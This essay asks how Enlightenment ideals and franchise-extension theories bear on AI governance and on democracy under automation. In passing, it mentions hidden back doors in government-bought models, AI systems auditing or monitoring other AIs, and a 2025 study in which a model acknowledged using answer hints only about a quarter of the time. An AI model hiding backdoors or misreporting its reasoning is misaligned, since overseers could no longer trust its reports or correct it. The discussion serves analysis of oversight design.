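France in 1789 fits the theory well. Bread was expensive, the crown was bankrupt, and more than half of the commoners' deputies in the Estates-General had legal backgrounds. The American Revolution fits less well, because free colonists were among the most prosperous people in the world and were resisting a distant parliament.

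After ChatGPT appeared, Turchin warned that AI could enlarge the surplus by taking over the work of lawyers and other professionals. A minority of American law graduates already started on about $190,000 a year, while a larger group started on $45,000 to $75,000. If AI does the research and drafting that firms give to junior lawyers, more graduates will have debts and ambitions but no prospect of a senior position.

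Turchin predicted in 2010 that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020, and he sees the events of that period as confirmation. One successful forecast is modest evidence, especially since "instability" covers many things and he has to estimate elite competition indirectly. Stanford researchers found that young people's employment declined in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with his warning, but the decline is not confined to elite professions.

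Turchin does not think revolution is inevitable. Britain avoided one despite severe pressure between the 1820s and the 1860s, which he attributes partly to a wider franchise, cheaper food after the repeal of the Corn Laws, and the emigration of millions. A government that faced mass displacement by AI could copy some of this by sharing income more widely. His theory implies that payments would relieve hardship among ordinary people but would do less for displaced professionals, who had expected status and influence as well as money.

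## Which Enlightenment ideals are proposed as guides, and what are the objections?

People who look to the eighteenth century for principles to govern AI usually choose from five ideals: government by consent with divided powers, liberty, public reason, equality and fraternity. The revolutionaries used these ideals against kings, churches and landowners, so applying them to software companies takes some adjustment. Each ideal also faces at least one serious objection.

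### Consent and divided power

The Declaration of Independence derives a government's just powers from "the consent of the governed". In *Federalist* 51, a newspaper essay published in February 1788 to win support for the new Constitution, Madison called dependence on the people the "primary control" on a government but thought "auxiliary precautions" were also needed. He wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and not to rely on them for their pay. He also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that members of each branch need a personal reason to resist encroachment by the others.

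A check of this kind needs someone who has both the legal power to stop an abuse and a motive to use that power. Many proposals for AI provide only one of these.

Bullock and colleagues begin from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect rights. Since AI could push a country toward either extreme, Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technology, public agencies in which people keep meaningful oversight of automated decisions, and regulations that can adapt as the technology changes.

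However, protecting against one danger can increase the other. If a government allows only licensed firms and its own agencies to use the most powerful models, criminals will find them harder to get, but the state will gain an advantage over its citizens. Releasing the models to everyone has the opposite effect. There is no agreed way to measure the corridor, and Bullock and colleagues accept that the right balance differs from one society to another. Legislators can use the idea as a reminder to consider both dangers, but not to predict which one a particular bill will increase.

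Fisher (2025), an American programmer, offers a more detailed plan in his short book *Liberty by Design*. He argues that governments now depend on "implicit guardrails", such as soldiers who refuse to fire on civilians and officials who report illegal orders, and that an automated agency would have neither. He would require all AI used by the government to obey the Constitution, as soldiers must. He would also have auditors examine how companies train the models the government buys, because a company can hide a back door that the government may not find even with full access to the finished model. Congress and the courts would have their own AI systems to oversee the executive's.

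Fisher illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A president orders the FBI's AI to build cases against his political enemies, and it refuses because the order is illegal. He then claims that a former rival is working with a foreign power, while AI systems abroad fabricate the evidence, and the FBI's AI agrees to investigate. But Congress's AI, which reviews every instruction the executive gives to an AI, detects that the target is the president's opponent and alerts a committee of senators. A model that obeys the law would not have been enough on its own, because a dishonest user can make an illegal request look lawful.

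Someone must also check the auditing systems. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people carefully supervise the building of the first very capable systems and then use those systems to audit their successors. He wants several chains, each started by a different organisation, with every AI auditing the others. The arrangement would break down only if all of them failed at once.

Madison would probably have asked about the senators' motives. If most of the committee belong to the president's party, they may ignore the alert. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. Fisher's plan needs a rule that lets the opposition act on a warning. Germany has such a rule for parliamentary inquiries, which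 the Bundestag must open if a quarter of its members demand it.

Power is harder to divide within companies than within governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have documents that set out how their AI should behave. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall calls these documents memos from enlightened leaders. Each company writes the rules, interprets them, enforces them and can rewrite them the next day.

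Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tries to make the model itself a check on power. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters: Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This gives the model something like a motive to refuse, but Anthropic trains the model and could train a successor without that motive.

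In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on them did as well as one trained on Anthropic's rules in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write workable rules. But Anthropic chose the method and was free to ignore the answers, whereas the state conventions of 1787–88 could have rejected the American Constitution.

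A company could reply that it is selling a product and that customers who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. That is a fair answer to someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't help a job applicant, because the employer chooses the AI that reads her application.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Madison called written limits that nobody can enforce "parchment barriers". An auditor may find out what a company is doing, but under the accord only the company can decide to stop.

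The best argument for the accord is that companies can adopt an audit in months, and Congress may later turn it into law. Hall suggests a stronger promise, in which a company would accept outside reviewers who could halt its work, but only if its competitors did the same, much as countries limit weapons only if their rivals do. This would reduce companies' fear of falling behind. But they would still have to want an agreement, and Hall admits that government pressure, competition and public demand are each too weak now to make them give up much power.

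### Liberty as independent judgement

Immanuel Kant answered the question "What is Enlightenment?" in a Berlin magazine in December 1784. He defined it as people's emergence from an immaturity that is their own fault, meaning an inability to use their understanding without someone else's guidance. It is their own fault if they lack courage rather than intelligence. His examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor to decide one's diet. "I need not think, so long as I can pay," he wrote, describing this attitude. People can now pay for a chatbot that provides a version of all three.

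Kant objected to people handing over the final judgement to others out of laziness or fear, but he did not want them to ignore experts. He thought few people could escape immaturity alone, but that a whole public probably would if it had the freedom to argue in print. His ideal therefore combines the personal habit of thinking for oneself with the political freedom to publish the results.

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, thought AI threatened the personal part. In "How the Enlightenment Ends", published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, he argued that in the eighteenth century a new technology, printing, had spread existing philosophical ideas, whereas AI was a powerful technology that still lacked a philosophy. He feared that AI would reach correct answers without being able to explain them, and that people would stop asking why. Since the Enlightenment, scientists had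 treated an unexplained result as unfinished work. If people accept conclusions they can't examine, they return to something like faith in an oracle.

Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher used the antibiotic halicin as an example in *The Age of AI* (2021). Researchers at MIT had trained a program on the effects of more than 2,000 molecules on bacteria and used it to search thousands of others. It picked out a compound that no chemist had suspected. The case also suggests a reply, which is that people can check a conclusion by its results before they understand the reasoning behind it. The researchers tested halicin on mice and then investigated how it kills bacteria. Similarly, Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, decades before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

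That reply works for drugs, bridges and mathematical proofs, which can be tested independently. It works much less well for a prison sentence or a decision to go to war, because no experiment can show that a sentence was just. In such cases people have to rely mostly on the reasons given, and asking the AI for its reasons may not help. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether they acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time.

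Kissinger's argument also depends on how people respond to having answers available. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey, who practised mathematics with only their books, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. Compared with the book group, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam without it. Pupils with the hints scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The harm came from the way the ordinary chatbot supplied answers, so a different design could largely prevent it, but pupils with the hints still learned no more than those with only books.

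Optimists about AI and liberty hope to use roughly this opening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) complains that public discussion dwells on the risks of AI and describes its benefits in platitudes about curing disease, without saying what people are striving for. The Cosmos Institute, which the entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded in 2024, has tried to answer this with an account based on reason, decentralisation and human autonomy. It supports a laboratory at Oxford whose director, the philosopher Philipp Koralus, proposed in 2025 that AI assistants should work more like Socrates. If someone were deciding whether to change jobs, the assistant would ask questions that expose her assumptions and let her reach her own conclusion. Koralus worries that an assistant that quietly frames people's choices could steer millions in the same direction.

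In 2025 Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers who met one of these standards would gain protection from certain lawsuits, and a negligent body would lose its authorisation. No single agency would decide how every model must behave. The plan could protect variety among models, which is relevant to the political part of Kant's ideal, but it wouldn't make anyone more willing to question a model's answer.

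Koralus's plan has a different weakness. The Turkish pupils did not choose which tool they received, but adults do, and many will prefer an assistant that simply tells them what to do. A government that banned such assistants would become one of the guardians whom Kant blamed for keeping people immature. Schools can reasonably require children to use assistants that question them, but designers can at most make independent thought easier for adults who want it. Nobody can examine everything, so it would be some achievement if people kept thinking for themselves about questions of conscience and how to vote.

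### Public reason

Public reason here means settling common questions by arguments that everyone can examine. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who sat in the French National Convention, had unusual faith in it. He drafted a constitution in early 1793, attacked the one the Convention adopted instead, went into hiding to avoid arrest, and died in prison in March 1794. In the history of human progress that he wrote while in hiding, he gave printing much of the credit, because cheap copies had "opened so many doors to truth".

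Printing made information cheap, and Hall thinks AI could do the same for the ability to find, analyse and use it. He uses the term "political superintelligence" for tools that help citizens and officials to understand reality and trade-offs better and to contest power. One of his examples is an AI delegate that works around the clock, watching council meetings, claiming benefits its owner has overlooked and suggesting how to vote. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that Americans knew more about their representatives when newspapers covered them more, and that representatives with more coverage worked harder.

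Condorcet also gave a mathematical reason for trusting voters. In 1785 he considered a group deciding a question with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each voter is right with probability *p*, and that one voter's mistakes are independent of another's. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time:

- All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, which is 21.6%.
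- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is 43.2%.
- The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

For any odd number of voters *n*, the general formula adds up the probabilities of every possible correct majority:

*P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

The majority in a group of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101, about 98%. Mistakes in one direction tend to cancel mistakes in the other, so a large group of mediocre judges can outperform a very good individual. When voters are usually wrong, larger groups do worse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

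Now suppose that everyone copies the same AI model's answer, so that there is effectively one vote. If the model is right 60% of the time, so is the majority, whether the group has 11 members or 11 million. Most of the majority's advantage in accuracy is lost well before everyone copies. The table gives the chance that a majority of 101 people is right when some of them copy one model and the rest judge independently, with 60% accuracy.

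| People who copy the model | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| 11 | 91% | 98% |
| 21 | 71% | 93% |
| 31 | 61% | 90% |
| 51 or more | 60% | 90% |

When 31 people copy a wrong answer, at least 51 of the other 70 must be right to outvote them, and on average only 42 will be. Even a model that is right nine times in ten makes this group of 101 less reliable, although it would make a committee of 11 more reliable.

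Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even if different companies had built them. This is also a problem for Fisher's plan to have independent AI systems audit each other, which works only if the systems don't share blind spots.

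Hall and his colleagues found what may be a political example in Japan, where AI models recommended that left-wing voters support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could access plenty of material from the party's website but very little from other parties or the established newspapers. One voter making this mistake would hardly matter, but thousands might receive the same recommendation on the same day.

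Hall regards such faults as solvable, by testing models on political questions and finding ways to pay newspapers for access. His own experiments suggest that delegates will need more work. An AI could reproduce professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed its advice. When he asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and two other organisations. That gives him some interest in a hopeful view of the technology, though he also argues that users should have guarantees against the companies that run their delegates.)

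The jury theorem doesn't settle the case against AI advice, for two reasons. First, real voters are far from independent because they already share newspapers, parties and friends, so the 98% in the first row overstates how accurate majority votes were before AI. Second, voters who argue with a model, or use it to find evidence they would have missed, may become more accurate without copying it. How much people copy models therefore matters as much as how good the models are. The theorem also doesn't apply to disputes about values, because Condorcet assumed a right answer and there may be none to a question such as how much to tax the rich to help the poor. Hall agrees that no amount of intelligence will remove such conflicts.

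### Equality and the AI dividend

Thomas Paine wrote *Agrarian Justice* in the winter of 1795–96, after his release from a French prison. His premise was that the earth in its natural state belongs to everyone. A farmer who cultivates a field owns the improvement, but nobody can separate the improvement from the land. Private ownership had therefore made the land more productive while depriving most people of their share of it. Paine proposed that owners keep the land and pay compensation, which he described as "not charity but a right".

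Every person would receive £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A farm labourer of the time earned something over £20 a year, so £15 could buy a cow and some tools. The money would come from a tax on inheritance, because at that moment nobody has to give up anything they already own. Paine worked out the sums for England, with a population of 7.5 million and £1,300 million of private wealth, one-thirtieth of which changed hands through death each year:

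| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wealth inherited each year | £43,333,333 |
| Tax of 10% on the £30,000,000 that goes to direct heirs | £3,000,000 |
| Tax of 20% on the £13,333,333 that goes to others | £2,666,666 |
| **Annual fund** | **£5,666,666** |
| £10 each for 400,000 people over 50 | £4,000,000 |
| £15 each for 90,000 people turning 21 | £1,350,000 |
| **Left over for people who are blind or disabled** | **£316,666** |

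(About 100,000 people would turn 21 each year, but he assumed that a tenth would decline the money.)

Proposals for an AI dividend resemble this scheme. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), Sam Altman suggested that the United States tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. He calculated that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade if share and land values roughly doubled. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would give each American adult about $11 a year, so the tax would matter only if the industry grew enormously. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise to give away part of any profits that reached a significant fraction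 of the world economy.

Paine's argument about land doesn't fit AI neatly. Training AI on text that millions of people wrote could be compared to fencing off a common inheritance, but a fence keeps other people out of a field, while readers can still use a book after a company has trained a model on it. Paine's other argument suits AI better. He thought nobody could become rich without society, so anyone who did owed it part of their wealth. He also noted that fortunes often came from paying workers too little. Neither point depends on whether the asset is a field or a data centre. His inheritance tax would need changes, though, because companies do not die. Altman's annual tax would apply to their value without waiting for shareholders' heirs to inherit.

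A common objection to any such payment is that people would stop working. The evidence suggests that payments of the sizes tested so far reduce work only slightly. In a study that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment there, though more people worked part-time. If AI does most of the work, this objection largely disappears.

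A harder objection to answer is that politicians can cut a dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor, facing a budget crisis, cut the state's dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Paine called his payment a right, but a right to money needs a legislature or court willing to enforce it. Whether elites would keep honouring that right depends on how much power ordinary people retain.

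Fisher doubts that money is the right thing to share. He argues that if intelligence becomes the most valuable resource, money may lose much of its role, and people who depend on a basic income may lose their sense of purpose. Everyone is now born with a brain of roughly similar power. He would preserve that equality by guaranteeing each person a certain amount of computing power, a "computational birthright" that people could not sell, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery.

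The ban on selling would stop poor people from trading away their share for a month's rent, but it could leave someone with plenty of computing power and unable to buy food. A cash payment lets people buy whatever they lack, including computing power. Fisher accepts that his plan needs far more energy than is available today, and he hopes that robots will cover the Moon with solar panels. A modest version, such as free access to good models through public libraries, would avoid the energy problem but would not keep people equal to companies that own millions of chips.

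Most of these schemes would also pay only the citizens of countries with large AI industries. Paine's premise was that the earth belongs to the whole human race, and the people whose writing trained the models live all over the world. Of the proposals above, the windfall clause comes closest to his premise because it is meant to benefit humanity broadly. But it is a voluntary promise, and no country can tax companies on another country's behalf.

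### Fraternity and Catholic solidarity

France adopted "liberty, equality, fraternity" as an official motto only in 1848, though Robespierre had suggested the words for soldiers' uniforms in 1790. Liberty and equality give people claims against a government, but fraternity is a feeling or a duty between citizens, and the revolutionaries had trouble turning it into law. The Le Chapelier Law of 1791 worked against fraternity by forbidding workers to form associations.

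A hundred years later, Pope Leo XIII complained about the consequences in his encyclical, or open letter, *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things") of 15 May 1891. He observed that the workmen's guilds had been abolished in the previous century and not replaced, so workers faced their employers alone. A few very rich men, he wrote, had laid on the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself". Le Chapelier had also compared poverty to slavery, but Leo drew the opposite conclusion and defended workers' right to form associations.

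Leo rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also rejected the view that free consent is enough to make a wage fair. He argued that someone who accepts bad terms out of necessity or fear is a victim of force, and that a wage should be enough to support a frugal worker. His argument applies readily to AI, since people who click "accept" on a company's terms, or let an employer's software monitor them, often have no practical alternative.

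Later popes developed two principles from this teaching. In 1931 Pius XI defined subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The state should therefore support families, unions and towns rather than replace them. In 1987 John Paul II described solidarity as a firm commitment to the good of all, because everyone is responsible for everyone. Solidarity resembles fraternity but applies to all people, not only fellow citizens. Subsidiarity has no counterpart in the French motto and contradicts Le Chapelier's doctrine that nothing should stand between the individual and the nation.

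Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He presented it ten days later at an event where Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke. In the pope's address, published in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he recalled the uprooted families and new forms of poverty that Leo XIII had seen, and said that AI was bringing a change "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences".

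He takes his precedent from the Church's own response to the Industrial Revolution, when Leo XIII decided that it could not remain distant while industry threatened people's dignity. Unlike most people who compare that period with AI, he makes no forecast about growth or jobs. His argument needs only the premise that AI threatens dignity on a large scale, so economic historians' disputes about when wages grew do not affect it. The precedent is awkward because *Rerum Novarum* came twenty years after Britain had given trade unions secure legal status, though the Church has responded to AI much sooner.

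Leo's central demand is that AI be "disarmed", by which he means freed from purposes that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. His examples are weapons beyond effective human control and algorithms that use prejudiced data to block access to healthcare or jobs. He compares this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The comparison has limits, since inspectors can count warheads but cannot easily tell a dangerous AI system from a useful one, and nine countries still have nuclear weapons after decades of campaigning.

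Leo's account of the person also differs from Kant's. Kant asked individuals to find the courage to think for themselves. Leo also calls people free and intelligent, but he adds that they have a vocation to love and worship. He insists that nobody rebuilds alone, and he uses the story of Nehemiah, who gathered the discouraged people of Jerusalem to repair the city's walls, each doing their part. For Leo, a person's worth does not come from productivity or cognitive performance. That point may become more important if machines surpass people at both, because anyone who bases human dignity on the power to reason would then have to justify that view. Kant's view also has an answer, because he based dignity on the capacity for moral choice, though no test of ability can measure that either.

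Secular critics can fairly object that the papacy was slow to accept the liberties it now defends. Pius VI condemned the Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1791, and the Church did not endorse religious freedom as a civil right until 1965. An institution with its own hierarchy may also be too comfortable with smaller hierarchies, including families and villages that oppress their members. People who do not share the Pope's faith have no reason to accept his authority, but they can accept the two principles without it. The European Union, for example, wrote subsidiarity into its treaties in 1992.

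A more practical objection is that solidarity is vague. Leo says that the Church has no technical answers, and a regulator could not tell from the word "disarmed" what to prohibit. The "just wage" was also vague in 1891, but others made it definite. John Ryan, an American priest, calculated in *A Living Wage* (1906) what a family needed to live on and then campaigned for minimum-wage laws. Massachusetts passed the first of these in 1912. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule that hospitals, schools and workplaces help to decide how they use it. Screenwriters won contract terms on AI in 2023 through the kind of association that *Rerum Novarum* had defended.

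### Whose ideals were they?

Many who announced these ideals did not apply them to everyone. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. Kant wrote in 1784 that guardians had taught "the entire fair sex" to fear independence, yet in 1797 he classed all women as passive citizens without a vote. He also made contemptuous remarks about Africans. The French republic closed women's political clubs in October 1793 and guillotined Olympe de Gouges a few days later.

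Some philosophers think these exclusions were built into the ideals, and were not just a failure to live up to good principles. Carole Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that the agreement among free men to govern themselves took for granted their authority over women. Charles Mills made a similar argument about race in *The Racial Contract* (1997), where he held that the people who wrote of equal persons had already decided who counted as a person, so slavery and empire were part of the arrangement. If Pateman and Mills are right, people who use these ideals to guide AI may copy the exclusions without noticing. The thousand people who helped write rules for a chatbot in 2023 were all Americans, although people in many countries use such systems.

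Some people in the eighteenth century rejected the exclusions. Condorcet argued in 1790 that rights come from the ability to reason and form moral ideas, which women share, so either nobody has rights or everyone has the same ones. Paine opposed slavery, and the payments he proposed were for women as well as men. In 1781 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, successfully sued for her liberty on the grounds that the state's new constitution declared all men free and equal.

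Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave the best-known reply in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. "This Fourth July is yours, not mine," he told a mostly white audience that had invited him to celebrate independence. He praised the signers of the Declaration, accused the country of betraying the principles of 1776, and argued that the Constitution, properly read, was a "glorious liberty document". Douglass had once agreed with the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who had called the Constitution a covenant with death.

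Others used the ideals in the same way. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, which Douglass attended in 1848, rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that all men and women are created equal. Ho Chi Minh quoted both the American and French declarations when he proclaimed Vietnam's independence in 1945. Mills himself came to think liberalism was worth repairing and defended a "black radical liberalism" in his later work.

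This history is evidence against the charge that the ideals can serve only the people who first wrote them down, but it does not show that words alone were enough. American slavery ended after a civil war, American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional right to vote, and France fought for eight years to keep Vietnam. People who claimed these rights succeeded when they also had votes, allies, armies or labour to withhold.

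People who do low-paid work for AI companies have begun to make similar claims. In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi voted to set up a union for content moderators. Some had worked for outsourcing firms, reading descriptions of violence and abuse to help train ChatGPT to avoid such material. They could bargain because the companies still needed people to do that work.

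## Would democracy survive if human labour lost its economic value?

Some economists and political scientists think ordinary people won the vote because the rich depended on them to work in factories, pay taxes and fight wars. If so, AI that could replace workers and soldiers might weaken democracy even if nobody set out to abolish it.

### Why the rich agreed to share power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that wealthy elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid revolution, even though a poor majority could then vote to tax the rich. Elites could have kept power and taxed themselves to pay the poor, but nobody had reason to believe that the payments would last. People can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Once the danger has passed, an elite that still holds power can stop paying.

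A simplified example shows how this works. It ignores discounting, so income next year counts as much as income today. Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, split equally between the rich and the poor. A revolt would permanently reduce that income to 70 a year and give all of it to the poor, but a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten.

- If the rich offer nothing, the poor get 50 a year. They revolt at the first opportunity and get 70.
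- If the rich hand over everything whenever a revolt is possible, the poor get 100 in one year and 50 in the other nine. That is an average of 55, so they still revolt.
- If the poor have the vote, they can tax the rich every year. A tax that leaves 75 for the poor and 25 for the rich makes both better off than a revolt would.

The rich would rather keep power and pay the poor 21 every year, which would be enough to prevent a revolt. But they would have no reason to pay in the nine safe years, and the poor know it. Giving people the vote solves this problem because the vote is hard to take back.

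Temporary payments can prevent a revolt only if:

*normal income of the poor + share of years with a threat × income of the rich ≥ income left after a revolt*

In the example, a revolt would have to be possible in at least four years out of ten (50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70). Acemoglu and Robinson concluded from this condition that well-organised workers who can often threaten revolt may be less likely to win the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them anyway. They suggested that this might explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Germany does not fit this explanation neatly, because men there could vote for the national parliament from 1871, although the parliament could not choose the government.

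The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, points out that the old elite distrusts the reformers too. Reformers could promise to compensate the elite for giving up power peacefully, but would have little reason to pay once in charge. An elite may therefore resist a reform, or even block a new technology, that could in principle make everyone richer.

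### The same example after automation

Now suppose that machines do most of the work. The income of the poor falls to 5, and surveillance and armed robots cut their chance of winning a revolt to 5%. If rebels who lose get nothing, a revolt is worth 5% of 70, or 3.5 a year. The poor already have 5, so the rich need not offer them votes or money. (Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds, so the chance of winning is an addition to their model.)

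The elite is safe in this example because revolts usually fail. Lower wages alone would make a revolt more tempting, since the poor would have less to lose. With an income of 5, they would accept their position only if their chance of winning were below about 7%.

The example also keeps total income at 100, while AI might make the economy much larger. If income rose to 1,000 and a revolt would still leave 70% of it, even a 5% chance of winning would be worth 35 a year to the poor. The rich would then have to offer them something, but could avoid sharing power by paying them slightly more than 300 in every tenth year, which would raise their average income above 35. So an elite made very rich by AI might share some of its wealth generously and still refuse to hold elections.

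In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, although they studied coups in later work. In existing democracies, the danger is that a leader or a wealthy group might end elections and survive the reaction. In March 1920, soldiers and right-wing politicians seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. About twelve million Germans went on strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Workers and officials could not stop a coup like this if machines could replace them.

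### How well does British history fit?

Britain extended the franchise in five main steps. The percentages below are approximate shares of people aged 21 or over.

| Reform act | Who gained the vote | Adults who could vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before reform | | 5% |
| 1832 | Mostly middle-class men | 7% |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | 16% |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside | 28% |
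| 1918 | Nearly all other men, and most women over 30 | 74% |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | 97% |

The first act came closest to being a response to revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In 2015 the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether unrest had made voters more favourable to reform. They counted the farm labourers' "Captain Swing" riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies, choosing these riots because many took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Places with more riots nearby later elected more supporters of reform. The voters were a privileged minority, so this is good evidence that violence persuaded part of the elite to share power.

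Fear was one motive among several. In a later article, Aidt and Franck examined how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when an early version of the bill passed a crucial stage by a single vote. Peaceful campaigning had an important influence, and some members supported reform because their counties would gain seats. Violence had some effect on the vote when it happened in towns, but not in the countryside.

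The act of 1832 also fits the theory less well than Grey's remark suggests, because it left nearly all workers without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that, in their model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does nothing to make future redistribution credible. The act makes more sense as a way to win over the middle class, so that workers who wanted more would have fewer allies. The Chartists, a mass movement of working people, later presented three huge petitions for the vote for all men. Parliament rejected all three, the last in 1848, during revolutions across much of Europe.

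Party competition explains the act of 1867 at least as well as the threat of revolt does. Crowds demanding the vote had broken into Hyde Park in London the previous summer, which supports the theory of revolt. But the Conservatives had just helped defeat a modest Liberal bill. Once in office, without a majority, they accepted amendments that made their own bill far more generous, partly because Benjamin Disraeli wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals.

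In a 2004 article, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a different reason for elites to want more voters. Politicians can win over a small electorate by doing favours for particular people, but in a large one they do better by promising services that help everyone. Growing Victorian cities badly needed sewers and clean water, and many wealthy people may have wanted politicians to concentrate on providing them. The theory doesn't depend on a threat of revolution, but it assumes that rich and poor share some problems.

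War contributed more to the act of 1918. Harold James, a Princeton historian, argues in Project Syndicate that both world wars widened the franchise because governments had to reward soldiers and their families. The act let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and it disqualified many conscientious objectors for five years. But it excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories. Large wars don't always have this effect, since Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 without giving its soldiers the vote.

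Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure all helped extend the vote, especially to women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer men gained it in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. As further evidence, they note that after reform, British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Inequality also fell, from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has all the income.

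Neither trend is strong proof. Much of the tax increase went to the First World War, and inequality fell before Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1909. The economic historian Charles Feinstein also argued in 1988 that the inequality estimates were unreliable. British history therefore suggests a mixture of causes, and automation would not affect them all equally. Robots could reduce the fear of riots and the need for soldiers. Parties would still compete for votes, but only as long as elections decided who governed.

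### Is democracy a fad?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, used this kind of theory to make a long-range forecast in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". He first noted that nearly all states were dictatorships from when they first appeared, about five thousand years ago, until democracy began to spread about two hundred years ago. Social trends lasting about two centuries have often reversed. Some ancient Greek cities were nearly democratic for a couple of centuries before they lost their freedom, and witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and disappeared over a similar period.

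This part of the argument depends heavily on which trends we choose. Garfinkel notes that Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years, and that states show no sign of disappearing. The historical record is a reason to doubt that democracy is permanent, but we can't tell from it how likely democracy is to end.

His economic argument is more informative. In a farming society, most wealth is land, which a new government can easily take and divide among the poor. Dividing a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that train their workers. Elections therefore threaten them less than they threatened landowners. Refusing elections is also riskier for them, because protesters gather easily in cities, governments need ordinary men for their armies, and unrest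 can interrupt long supply chains.

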